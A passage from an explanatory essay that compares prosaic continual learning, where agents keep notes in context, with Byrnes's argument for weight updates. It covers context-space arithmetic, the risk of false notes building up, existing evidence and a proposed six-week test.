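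The opposing view, called prosaic continual learning, is that for most practical purposes, models don't need to update their weights. After finishing a task, an agent writes a few short memories that stay in its context and saves detailed documentation to look up later. This view relies on three premises. First, what an agent needs to learn on the job is mostly specific information, such as which language a company prefers or where it keeps its documents. Second, models will get better at writing and using notes, partly because developers can train them by rewarding a model when its notes help a fresh copy do well. Third, any gains in intelligence can wait for the next model, which inherits the notes.

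Space for memories probably isn't the problem. If a context window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them, the other half is free for memories. Ten tasks a day that each add 1,000 tokens would fill that half in 50 days, and by then a newer model may be available to condense the notes. If the tasks added only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days.

The strongest objection to this proposal is that its calculation counts tokens and ignores mistakes. Half the context window, or 500,000 tokens, holds 10,000 notes of 50 tokens each. If 1% are false, the agent starts every session with 100 false statements in its context. A newer model that condenses the notes may remove some of these, but it could also turn others into general rules stated with confidence. The proposal therefore needs frequent checks against a record as much as it needs space. Its supporters can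 fairly answer that a better model will write fewer false notes and notice more of the old ones, but the training method they suggest is only a sketch and has not been tested.

The two views lead to different predictions about a job that lasts weeks in an unfamiliar domain. An agent might, for example, work for six weeks in a laboratory that studies an invented science in which each concept depends on earlier ones.

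| | Byrnes's argument | Prosaic continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| First days | Quick progress as the agent records facts | The same |
| Later weeks | Progress levels off on problems that need new concepts | Progress continues as long as the notes stay accurate |
| Longer context or better notes | Help mainly with problems like earlier ones | Help with new problems too |
| Training the weights on the same records | Could help a great deal, if the method is good enough | Adds little |

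Under Byrnes's argument, reviews would also catch fewer mistakes, because a reviewer without the right concepts would repeat the original misunderstanding.

The existing evidence, from Continual-ARC and Earthborne Rangers, is a poor match for this test because neither experiment took weeks or required a whole new set of concepts. In Continual-ARC, notes hardly helped with new puzzles, but training the weights did help. This fits Byrnes's prediction, although the trained model learned from a stronger model. In Earthborne Rangers, going from 10 to 18 games made little difference, which could be the leveling off Byrnes expects or just a result of poor notes. Newer models did learn more from the same practice, as the prosaic view predicts.

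For many jobs, the choice between these views may matter less than it seems. An agent can understand a new employer's pricing rules, for example, without learning new concepts. In such work, the prosaic view looks more plausible, and the accuracy of the notes is likely to be the tighter limit. Researchers could test the harder case by giving one agent its notes from the first week and another its notes from all six, then setting both the same new problems in the invented science. Comparing them with a third agent, whose weights were trained on the six weeks of records, would show whether the notes had left anything out.
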